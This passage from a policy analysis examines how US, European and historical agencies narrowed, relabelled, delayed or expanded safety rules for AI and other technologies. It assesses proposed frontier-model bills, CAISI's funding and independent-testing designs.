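Comparing the six AI rules with the three older ones can show at what point a rule tends to change and which explanations fit best. It cannot show how often agencies weaken safety duties, because most of these cases drew attention by going wrong. In the table, an explanation rated "strong" accounts for most of the shortfall, "some" for part of it and "weak" for little or none. These ratings are judgments, and the ones for frontier testing rely heavily on accounts from anonymous officials.

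| Case and duty | Agency's core mission | Whom it polices | Where the rule changed | Who gained | Self-interest | Lack of capacity | Orders from above | Unclear wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies: safeguard high-impact AI or stop using it | Varies, from health care to immigration enforcement | Itself | Labels on individual tools | Offices whose tools escaped the safeguards | Some | Strong before 2024, some since | Weak | Strong |
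| California: list high-risk systems | Prisons; unemployment benefits | Itself | Answers to the state's survey | Agencies that avoided scrutiny and perhaps later costs | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some |
| New York City: enforce audits of hiring software | Consumer and worker protection | Others | Definition of a covered tool, then enforcement | Employers | Some | Some | Weak | Some |
| US frontier models: test before release | Measurement and standards | Others | Drafting of the June 2026 order | Treasury, NSA, National Cyber Director | Some | Weak | Strong | Weak |
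| Pentagon: test weapons independently | Fighting | Itself | Size of the test office | Programmes that left its oversight list | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| EU: name authorities and apply the AI Act | Varies, often communications | Mostly others | Missed deadline, then an amended Act | Communications regulators, the AI Office, companies | Some | Weak | Strong for the postponement | Weak |
| AEC: regulate reactor safety | Building a nuclear industry | Others | Research money and test results | Utilities and the breeder programme | Strong | Some | Some | Weak |
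| FAA: certify the 737 MAX | Air safety | Others, partly through Boeing's staff | Boeing's description of MCAS | Boeing, until the crashes | Some | Some | Some | Weak |
| State and DHS: assess privacy risks | Diplomacy; security | Itself | Timing and depth of the assessment | Offices that wanted the technology | Some | Some | Strong at DHS since 2025 | Weak |

Self-interest rates as strong only for the AEC and two of California's agencies. The AEC policed an industry and the Californian agencies policed themselves, so that difference does not explain much. All three controlled the evidence. The AEC ran the cooling tests, and the corrections department knew which scores it used. But the VA also polices itself and holds the evidence about its own tools, and it labelled them freely, so control of evidence lets an agency weaken a rule but does not give it a reason to.

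### Six ways a rule changes

Across these cases, officials narrowed a definition, relabelled a system, let a deadline pass, relied on complaints for enforcement, moved the task to another office or withheld results. No agency announced that it would ignore a rule.

Narrowing a definition has the widest effect because one decision covers everybody, as with New York's three tests. This usually happens in the open. The city published its drafts, and OPM published its hiring memo. A narrow definition also makes relabelling easier. Brookings found that for more than half of the 32 federal uses that lost a risk label between 2024 and 2025, agencies justified the change by saying that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

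Relabelling affects one system at a time, and an outsider has to compare two versions of a list to notice it. The label may be the tool's stage of development, as with ICE's licence plate reader. DHS's January inventory listed the Coast Guard's high-impact tool for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, but FedScoop found from the July version that the tool had been in operation since September 2024.

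A missed deadline is much easier to see, which may be why some agencies catch up after missing one. DHS, for example, filled in most of its safeguard entries about three months late. Legislators sometimes move a date because they cannot agree on anything else. In 2025 Colorado's legislature tried and failed to narrow the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, then postponed the main compliance dates to mid-2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

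Relying on complaints failed in New York because applicants seldom knew of violations. Withholding results also makes problems harder for anyone to notice. The AEC's silence about its cooling tests had this effect, and the Pentagon's missing annual reports and DHS's "draft" privacy forms could have it too. Moving a task to another office can weaken a rule even when that office is competent, because the office has its own view of what the danger is. For example, frontier AI testing shifted towards hacking when agencies that deal with hacking took it over.

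### Which predictions held

Wilson's theory of mission fits more of the cases than any other theory. New York's consumer department put little effort into auditing statistics, the AEC took money from safety research to build reactors, and diplomats wrote two-page privacy assessments. It was worse at predicting which tools agencies would try to exempt.

Medical tools are central to the VA's work, so the theory suggests that the VA would try to exempt them from the safeguards. Instead it labelled more uses high-impact than any other department. Government Executive lists among them a call-centre voice bot, which a department looking for exemptions could easily have left out. The VA also had most of the uses that agencies flagged in 2024, before the current memo, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). Hospitals' habit of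 checking equipment could reconcile this pattern with the theory, but that explanation comes after the fact. Evidence of how the VA's staff treated software before 2024 would make it more convincing.

Other agencies also complied against their apparent interest. DHS's first privacy office published long accounts of the risks in a programme the department wanted. In July DHS's Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, accepted the high-impact label for its Answer Engine tool. Its compliance was incomplete because DHS marked the appeal process as not applicable, although Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the tool could lead to someone being detained or kept off a flight.

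Niskanen's original theory poorly explained the New York case and the contest over frontier models, where the agencies did not appear to be seeking money. His revised theory, that agencies seek spare money, remains untested here because none of the cases includes figures on how much an agency had.

The evidence that concern for reputation makes agencies comply is mixed. ICE kept the high-impact label on a face-recognition app that Congress was watching, and British departments filled their register soon after a newspaper reported that it was nearly empty. But California's corrections department was still denying that it used automated decision systems months after journalists had named them.

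Pressman and Wildavsky's account, in which failure becomes more likely as more approvals are needed, fits the Dutch plan for ten coordinated regulators. It fits less well where one office could have finished the job alone, as with California's form or the SBA governance board that never met. Huber and McCarty would expect skilled agencies to try harder, but NASA, which has plenty of engineers, did not carry out the independent review of its only high-impact tool. Bargaining among offices explains the contests in Washington and Europe well, but it explains little about an agency acting alone. The cases rarely test the argument about drift between vetoes, because a president or a cabinet secretary can rewrite most of the American AI rules without a vote in Congress.

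### The case against self-interest

A sceptic could attribute most of the table to limited capacity rather than self-interest. Congress and city councils gave agencies new duties and very little money. Bednar (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that even presidents fail to carry out their agendas because agencies lack capacity. He used a survey of federal executives, more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies, and found that capacity varies more between agencies than people often assume. If so, we should expect uneven compliance with a uniform AI rule even if every agency wants to comply.

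Presidents also write many of the rules themselves. Stanford HAI counted one AI-related federal regulation in 2016 and 58 in 2025, 28 of them from the Executive Office of the President. The Commerce Department has become more active too, mainly through export controls. The count includes executive orders and measures that remove restrictions, so it indicates who issues instructions on AI, not how strict they are. With so many instructions coming from the White House, an agency may appear to be drifting when it is following the latest one. *Mapping the Rise of Bureaucratic AI Governance*, an April 2026 conference paper, uses text analysis to study how ideology, legal authority and capacity shape the AI rules that agencies write.

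Officials' own politics may matter as well as their agency's interests. *Personnel is Policy*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, matched federal rulemaking data with personnel and voter registration records. Career officials whose politics differ from the president's often run important rulemakings, and the rules they oversee take longer, attract more negative comments and face more court challenges. Agency leaders may give these officials harder rules, which would account for some of the difference. But if disagreement with the president causes the delay, two offices with the same mission and budget could carry out an order differently depending on who runs them.

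The most damaging sceptical objection is that almost any change in a rule benefits somebody, so the column on who gained cannot establish a motive. Suppose that 1,000 offices each have an important AI tool, and 300 of them would bend a rule to protect it. Of those 300, 60 percent relabel the tool, compared with 30 percent of the 700 honest offices, which find the wording confusing. That makes 180 self-interested relabellings and 210 honest ones. If the self-interested offices give no reason 80 percent of the time and the honest ones half the time, 144 of the 249 unexplained relabellings are self-interested, or 58 percent. Even with these invented rates, which are fairly unfavourable to the agencies, an unexplained relabelling of an important tool is only slightly more likely than not to be self-interested.

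DHS's July inventory also contains errors that helped nobody. The department deleted its entry for AskTSA, which sorted customers' questions, without giving a reason. It explained why it had downgraded a visa database but not why it had downgraded CBP's identity tool. ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year before the inventory recorded that, and ICE then described its risks and vendor fully. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings attributed some of the unevenness to the many different people who fill in the entries. Careless errors like these make any single suspicious entry weaker evidence of self-interest.

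These objections hold for most cases in the table, which is why self-interest usually rates "some" or "weak". They are less convincing where the agency could easily have been honest and had a known reason not to be, as with the California corrections department's risk scores and the AEC's cooling tests. Self-interest therefore explains a few serious omissions well but explains the general lateness and disorder poorly.

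### Drift towards more rule

Agencies can also apply rules more strictly than the drafters wrote them. Some departments treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact, and CBP at first gave that label to tools that ICE would have exempted. These agencies were policing themselves, so self-policing does not always lead to a narrow reading of the rules.

The largest dispute about expansion concerns the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 as voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The critics' case appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024). (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) The essay argues that a modest instruction from Congress grew into a regulatory regime in three steps:

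- NIST wrote a framework so broad that nobody could fully comply with it, including advice to consult environmental groups and trade associations about trade-offs between social values.
- President Biden's 2023 order cited the framework about half a dozen times, and OMB's 2024 memo told agencies to adopt further practices from it "as appropriate".
- Bills in Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado made it the standard for companies' own risk programmes, and Colorado's became law.

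According to the essay, a president could also extend OMB's rules, without asking Congress, to contractors and grant recipients, who employ more than a fifth of American workers.

Part of this argument fails because Congress asked for much of what the essay dislikes. The U.S. Code calls for a "voluntary" framework, but it also directs NIST to define aspects of trustworthy AI that include fairness, bias and ethics, and to support standards for detecting bias. The critics have a better case on sustainability and social responsibility, which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats as core concepts but the statute doesn't name. However, the statute's list ends with "other properties" common to all sectors, which leaves NIST some room to include them.

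The framework also had support from both parties. NIST says the framework reflects principles from Trump's December 2020 order, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) argued that those principles had become well established among companies and officials. NIST held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. That process may explain the framework's breadth better than NIST's ambition does, because the easiest way to satisfy many participants is to include everyone's concerns.

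NIST also did not make the framework binding. The White House and OMB pressed it on agencies, and Colorado's legislature wrote it into law. The essay traces the state bills to a working group convened by a privacy nonprofit, and does not suggest that NIST wrote them. *Welcome to the Techlash*, from R Street, another think tank wary of regulation, quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who accepts the framework as flexible guidance but objects to how Biden's order seemed to use it. On this view, elected leaders expanded the rule and the agency mostly supplied the text. NIST gained influence but no enforcement power. The statute authorised up to $64 million for its AI work in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but Congress still had to appropriate the money.

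Other critics think the framework is too lenient. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi (2024) objected that NIST's risk frameworks avoid concrete measures and outcomes, while lawmakers and commentators suggest that following them should protect companies from liability. Both criticisms stem from the framework's vagueness, which can make it demanding if a regulator decides what satisfies it, and lenient if a company can cite it in court as proof of care. The states have so far been more hesitant than Choi feared. Colorado postponed its law, and Texas, whose draft bill the essay singled out, passed a version in 2025 without most of the duties on private companies.

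NIST is revising the framework because the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told it to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, a House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would require federal agencies to use the framework. Enacting the bill would settle the complaint that voluntary guidance became compulsory without a vote. But unless the law fixed a particular version, a president could still change what agencies must do by telling NIST to edit the framework.

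## Which rule designs resist drift

A president can weaken a flexible rule by changing its guidance, and an agency can weaken a precise one by relabelling a tool. In the 1980s, political scientists explained why protecting a rule against agencies often exposes it to later politicians, and why protecting it against later politicians often exposes it to agencies.

### How legislators try to bind agencies

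McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators control agencies mostly in advance, through procedure. Requirements for notice, public comment and a written record slow an agency down and warn the legislators' allies before a decision is final. Other procedures favour interests the legislators choose by deciding who bears the burden of proof. A drug company, for example, has to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the 1976 toxic substances law, the EPA had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it, and it restricted hardly any of the roughly 50,000 on sale.

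The theory explains legislators' aims better than it explains the results. In 1998 Steven Balla tested it on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors and found that the comment process did not favour the doctors Congress had meant to help.

Legislators also have to find out when an agency strays. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, from "fire alarms", in which citizens and interest groups complain. They thought legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because on patrol Congress spends most of its time on decisions nobody minds, whereas with alarms the complainants do the searching. But alarms work only if the people harmed know about the harm, and New York's job applicants seldom did.

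Horn and Shepsle replied to McCubbins and his colleagues in 1989 that controlling an agency is a different problem from controlling what later politicians do with it. If CAISI answered closely to the Commerce Secretary, it could not drift far from what the Secretary wanted, but the next Secretary could turn it to other purposes. Giving CAISI its own income and a director with a fixed term would make it hard for later politicians to redirect, but also hard for them to correct.

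Moe (1989) added that a law's opponents usually help write it, and they ask for structures that will not work well. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970, it let the agency set workplace rules but put research in a different department and appeals in a separate commission. Supporters make the design worse too, because they fear losing the next election and load the agency with deadlines and detailed duties that a hostile successor cannot easily undo. An agency that seems badly designed may therefore be working as some of its designers intended. Moe's evidence shows that this happens, but it came from only a few American agencies and doesn't establish how common the pattern is.

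### Seven designs and how agencies get round them

**Countable definitions.** An agency has least discretion when a definition depends on something an outsider can count. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable AI models, covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in stages. But such limits go out of date. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then in two years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with a ninth of the computing. People also adjust to stay just below a limit, as New York employers can by giving their software 30 points instead of 40. Broad wording does not guarantee coverage either, as California's empty first inventory showed.

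Rules can require **a separate tester**, because an office that wants a tool has a reason to test it gently. The privacy officer at DHS, who had no stake in the programmes she reviewed, produced much better assessments than the State Department's part-time official did. Separate testing is slower, because outsiders are less familiar with a system and take longer to understand it. Leaders can also keep the tester formally separate but shrink it, as Hegseth did with the Pentagon's test office.

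**Protected budgets.** Congress can reserve money for a testing office or let it charge fees. Since 1992 drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's reviewing in return for deadlines, and approvals have become much faster. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others. The FDA disputed the data, though a corrected analysis still found a difference in the same direction. Fees also give companies influence, because the FDA negotiates the terms with them every five years. Even with a protected budget, a department can leave the office's jobs unfilled.

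Requiring agencies to publish results is inexpensive and lets outsiders do some of the checking. It seems to work best when outsiders can see that something is missing, as with Britain's nearly empty register. But officials who expect to see an assessment in the newspapers will write less in it. They can also fill it with stock phrases or, as DHS did with its privacy forms, call it a draft. Requiring agencies to keep old versions online would help, because journalists found most of the federal relabelling by comparing two inventories.

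**Outside audit.** New York State's auditors found potential problems that the city's department had missed in bias audits. But they reported two and a half years after enforcement began, and an agency can accept an auditor's advice without acting on it.

An auditor may also be independent of industry but not of government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and also decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, check these judgments. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. One of the suggested centres belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Hegseth stopped the institute's work for the Pentagon's test office in 2025.

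Delay usually helps an agency that dislikes a rule. OMB reverses this by requiring agencies to stop using non-compliant tools, and the VA finished its paperwork by the April deadline. Stopping tools by default can hurt the people who benefit from them, such as patients whose hospital has to switch off a cancer-detection program because a form is late. It also gives agencies a stronger reason to classify tools as outside the rule, so a harsher default needs a tighter definition of which tools the rule covers.

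**A right to sue** lets a court act when an agency, its leaders and its auditors would all rather not. In 1971 a lawsuit under environmental law made the Atomic Energy Commission do assessments it had tried to leave to others. Courts have given privacy assessments weaker support. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had no standing to demand one from a presidential commission. This may partly explain why environmental reviews became a serious constraint while many privacy assessments ran to two pages. The drawback is delay, as agencies took an average of four and a half years to finish a full environmental review in the 2010s. A right to sue also depends on a duty to notify people, because they cannot sue over a tool they have never heard of. The Office of Management and Budget dropped that duty in 2025.

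### Rewriting the "principal basis" test

OMB could combine several of these designs by replacing its definition of high-impact AI with something like this:

> An AI use is high-impact if an official sees the AI's output before making a decision that significantly affects a person's rights, safety, benefits or job, or if the AI determines which cases the official sees. The safeguards apply until an examiner outside the agency signs a finding that the use does not meet this definition.

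The new wording would cover a tool that scores scholarship essays, even if an official reads every essay, and a tool that supplies addresses to immigration officers. It would also cover some harmless tools, such as one that sorts a caseworker's files by date, and the examiner would have to exempt these.

Choosing the examiner is difficult. Federal law bars agencies from giving their inspectors general responsibility for running programmes, and approving tools comes close to that. GAO belongs to Congress, and the Supreme Court held in 1986 that its head may not exercise executive power. Officials from another agency might trade favours with the agency they examine. A small office at OMB is probably the most practical choice, although OMB also wants agencies to adopt AI faster.

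The work would be manageable. Agencies listed 3,166 uses without the high-impact label in 2025. If a tenth of them needed a finding and each took three working days, the examiners would need about 950 days a year, or four to five full-time staff.

The signature would not stop agencies from trying to relabel tools. Suppose the safeguards take 400 hours of staff time for one tool, and preparing a request to the examiner takes 60. If the examiner refuses, the agency spends 460 hours in total. Asking takes less time on average than applying the safeguards right away whenever the chance of refusal is below 85 percent (60 + 400p < 400). So agencies would ask often, and the rule would depend on the examiner's judgment. Publishing the refusals would make hopeless requests more embarrassing.

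An agency that expected a refusal could try other routes:

| Agency's next move | Closest precedent | Possible repair | What the agency could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool off the inventory | The SBA's fraud-detection pilot | Bar payment for any AI tool without an inventory number | Use an AI feature that arrives in software it already has |
| Call the tool a pilot | ICE's licence plate reader | Require a signature for any move back to pilot, and end pilots after 180 days | Start a second pilot under another name |
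| Retire the tool and list a similar one | The refugee office's child-safety tool at HHS | Make the agency name the tool that each new one replaces | Deny the connection |
| Record that officials decide before they see the output | OPM's argument about independent review | Keep logs of when officials open the file and the output | Have officials open each file for a few seconds |
| Apply the safeguards but test only easy cases | New York's pooled audits | Publish the test data or let outsiders repeat the test | Plead security or privacy |

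Each repair makes the rule longer and harder to evade. Beyond some point, honest offices would do most of the extra work, because they would follow every step.

An agency could also send the examiner more requests than a small office can handle. OMB would then have to decide what happens to unanswered requests. If approval became automatic after 30 days, a backlog would free tools from the safeguards, much as a silent finance ministry in Germany can take over a case against its own tax offices. If the safeguards stayed in force, agencies could fairly complain that useful tools were stuck in a queue, and might persuade the White House to exempt whole categories. The examiner could also become too strict, for the same reason as the FDA's reviewers.

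None of this would bind a president who wanted a looser rule, because OMB could rewrite the memo again. Congress could put the test in a statute, but a badly worded test would then be hard to correct.

### Three bills on frontier models

Frontier models have no such statute. In an August 2026 letter, a group of senators argued that reviewing these models properly requires a law as well as Trump's June order (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). Three main proposals were before Congress by early December. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

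| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, with Rep. Jay Obernolte on the July version only | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Can a company release a model without approval? | Yes, unless the government orders a stop | No | Yes, if it meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |

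The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains several good protections against lenient auditors. A company could not hire an auditor in which it has a financial interest, or make payment depend on the audit's result. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, who must send each report to the regulator and the company at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes first. GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent, and state attorneys general could sue if the federal government did not.

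The text gives the regulator much more room. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the regulator, an Under Secretary, whereas the Senate confirms the Pentagon's test director. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and so could remove models from the law's coverage but not add a dangerous one that took less computing to train. Companies' fees would cover only the cost of a registration system. The verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and honest experts could easily disagree about that.

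Delay could do the most damage. The July text gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for granting a licence. Very large developers do not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the first licence goes to one that can take on a client. A regulator could therefore postpone the duty indefinitely, without breaking the law, by finding every applicant slightly unqualified. In the EU, late standards and delays by governments led to a similar postponement, but legislators had to vote for it. The simplest remedy would be a fixed start date, with government testers as a fallback.

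The bill's emergency powers have the opposite default from OMB's memo. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for 90 days at a time on full findings. When an order expires, the model can return unless the Secretary acts again. This protects companies from the kind of improvised intervention that took Anthropic's models offline in June, but it also means a model can return because the Secretary is inattentive.

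The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, noted that states would mostly keep control over how people use AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the bill's much longer parent draft harmful overall because of its similar but broader limits on the states, although he considered that draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed. A ban on state rules also removes a second enforcer, so drift at the federal agency would matter more. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Trahan's November revision instead made the federal rules a minimum and added the risk of AI systems improving themselves.

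The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a model is released, so a regulator that did nothing would hold models back. A lenient regulator could still approve everything, but an official would have to sign each approval and could be blamed for it later. The more likely danger is therefore excessive caution, or approval that depends on whether the president likes the company.

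The SAFE AI Act draft relies on government evaluators. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists civil penalties, emergency powers and freedom for states to go further. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, so a victim would not have to wait for the regulator. The bill would allow, but not require, CAISI to limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. Officials might well have left such a power unused in a year when the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

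Evaluators who work inside a company learn more than visitors do, which is why the NRC stationed inspectors at every reactor after Three Mile Island. They can also come to see things as the company does, so the NRC moves its inspectors to other plants after some years. Carrying out the draft would take far more staff than CAISI has. Even if all of CAISI's roughly 30 people did nothing else, each of the five leading developers would get only six. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a testing requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep up with new models, and that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

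The Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force, has moved sooner by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It could act quickly because it didn't need a legislature's approval, and the White House could drop the requirement just as quickly for the same reason.

Congress has been slow to pass AI bills. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 votes, so they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.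 Trump will therefore influence any law that passes before 2029. Once a law passes, an agency could drift towards his preferences without much fear that Congress would correct it, as in the example of the 45-day testing rule.

### Funding or moving CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a less ambitious plan that the House science committee took up in June, would write CAISI's present work into law and authorise $20 million a year, compared with about $15 million now. Transformer reports that some members wanted an amount closer to the $100 million in the FRONTIER Act's parent draft, but a procedural rule capped it. Congress could still provide less in a later spending bill.

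Writing CAISI into law would make it harder for a president to abolish, but it would not have stopped the White House from removing CAISI's head or, reportedly, pausing its reports. To prevent that, the law would also have to set a term for the director and require CAISI to publish. Horn and Shepsle's trade-off applies here, because a director whom the White House cannot easily remove could also ignore reasonable instructions.

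The bill would also commission a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some members have considered the Departments of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. Energy has laboratories, nuclear secrets and supercomputers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to put compulsory model testing there. But Energy also has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, and it inherited the AEC's job of developing nuclear power. The War Department has the most classified expertise, but it wants to use these models itself and recently cut its test office. Every large department with the necessary skills also has a use for AI, so moving CAISI to one of them would replace one conflict of interest with another. An independent agency would avoid this, though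 it would lack a cabinet secretary to defend it and might struggle to hire.

### Rules that a later government can learn

Clear, stable rules may have a weakness. Peterson models a government that adopts AI for administrative decisions and builds a review process to keep them lawful. Some actions are plainly legal, some are plainly illegal, and many are contested. The review passes or flags each action. A successor, who may be an autocrat, inherits the process and can study where the boundary between passing and flagged actions lies.

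Peterson's main result is that better records and more standard criteria at first reduce abuse, because they make blatant violations easy to detect. Once those violations have stopped, the same improvements can increase the danger, because a hostile government can use them to learn which disguised abuses will pass. Suppose a political appointee wants to cut off a critic's grant, and each redrafted justification has a 20 percent chance of passing an automated check. The chance that at least one passes is about 96 percent after 15 attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁵), but 36 percent if the system allows only two. In an older bureaucracy, the appointee would have to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist.

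Federal agencies already show a mild form of this learning. They came to use "not the principal basis" as the standard reason for removing a risk label, and they would soon learn others from an outside examiner's published findings. Peterson concludes that governments can still use standard rules, but should preserve what overseers can see while limiting what insiders can learn. Limits on resubmission, a record of failed attempts and unpredictable spot checks would all do this.

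One reply to Peterson's argument is that a determined government may not bother with disguise. DHS reportedly dismantled its central privacy reviews, which is simpler than gaming them. Records also help expose abuse after it happens. When the San Francisco court ruled against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the evidence included the official memo and what the government had conceded about its claims. The model also rests on assumptions about future governments that nobody can yet test. Vague rules are dangerous too, because they let a hostile successor government choose the reading it likes. Peterson's argument is therefore a better reason to add safeguards to a clear rule than to leave the rule vague.

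### The case for fewer regulators

If agencies bend rules to suit themselves, perhaps legislators should create fewer agencies. In *Law Proofing the Future*, which offers "a defense of doing less", Dickinson (2026) argues that panics over new technology, from the printing press to chatbots, tend to produce laws that age badly. In his view, legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it, large companies will shape any new regulator, officials will enforce the rules selectively, and slow procedures will keep outdated rules in force. He argues that general law on fraud, negligence, contract and crime already applies to AI, and that judges can adapt it case by case.

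Several of the cases here support him. New York's special law on hiring software led to few audits and hardly any enforcement, while older anti-discrimination laws remained the main threat to employers with biased tools. Frontier developers dealt with half a dozen competing federal offices in 2026. A judge hearing a negligence case also has no programme to protect or budget to enlarge.

But general law depends on officials too. Prosecutors and civil rights agencies decide which cases to bring, and the Trump administration's attack on the law of unintentional discrimination shows that new leaders can weaken general law. Dickinson's own case study of officials misusing discretion is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. Prosecutors stretched its vague ban on exceeding "authorized access" until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. Dickinson could reply that the Act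 covers a particular technology, but the trouble came largely from vague wording, which is also common in general law.

Lawsuits also come after the harm, and only if the victim can trace it, so they work better against a chatbot that defames a named person than against software that quietly ranks applicants. They also give developers too little reason to prevent harms larger than they could pay for. If a developer with $1 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of causing $50 billion in damage, the expected harm is $50 million a year, but the company's expected liability is at most $1 million. This problem is smaller for the largest developers, which could pay far more, and compulsory insurance might cover some of the gap for the others.

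General law is least useful against the government's own AI. People can sue federal agencies for damages only where Congress has consented, and that consent excludes many decisions that involve policy judgment. The decision to use a tool before testing it may be one of them. Someone wrongly flagged by an untested federal tool would have a better chance in court under a statute that lists the tests the agency must do.
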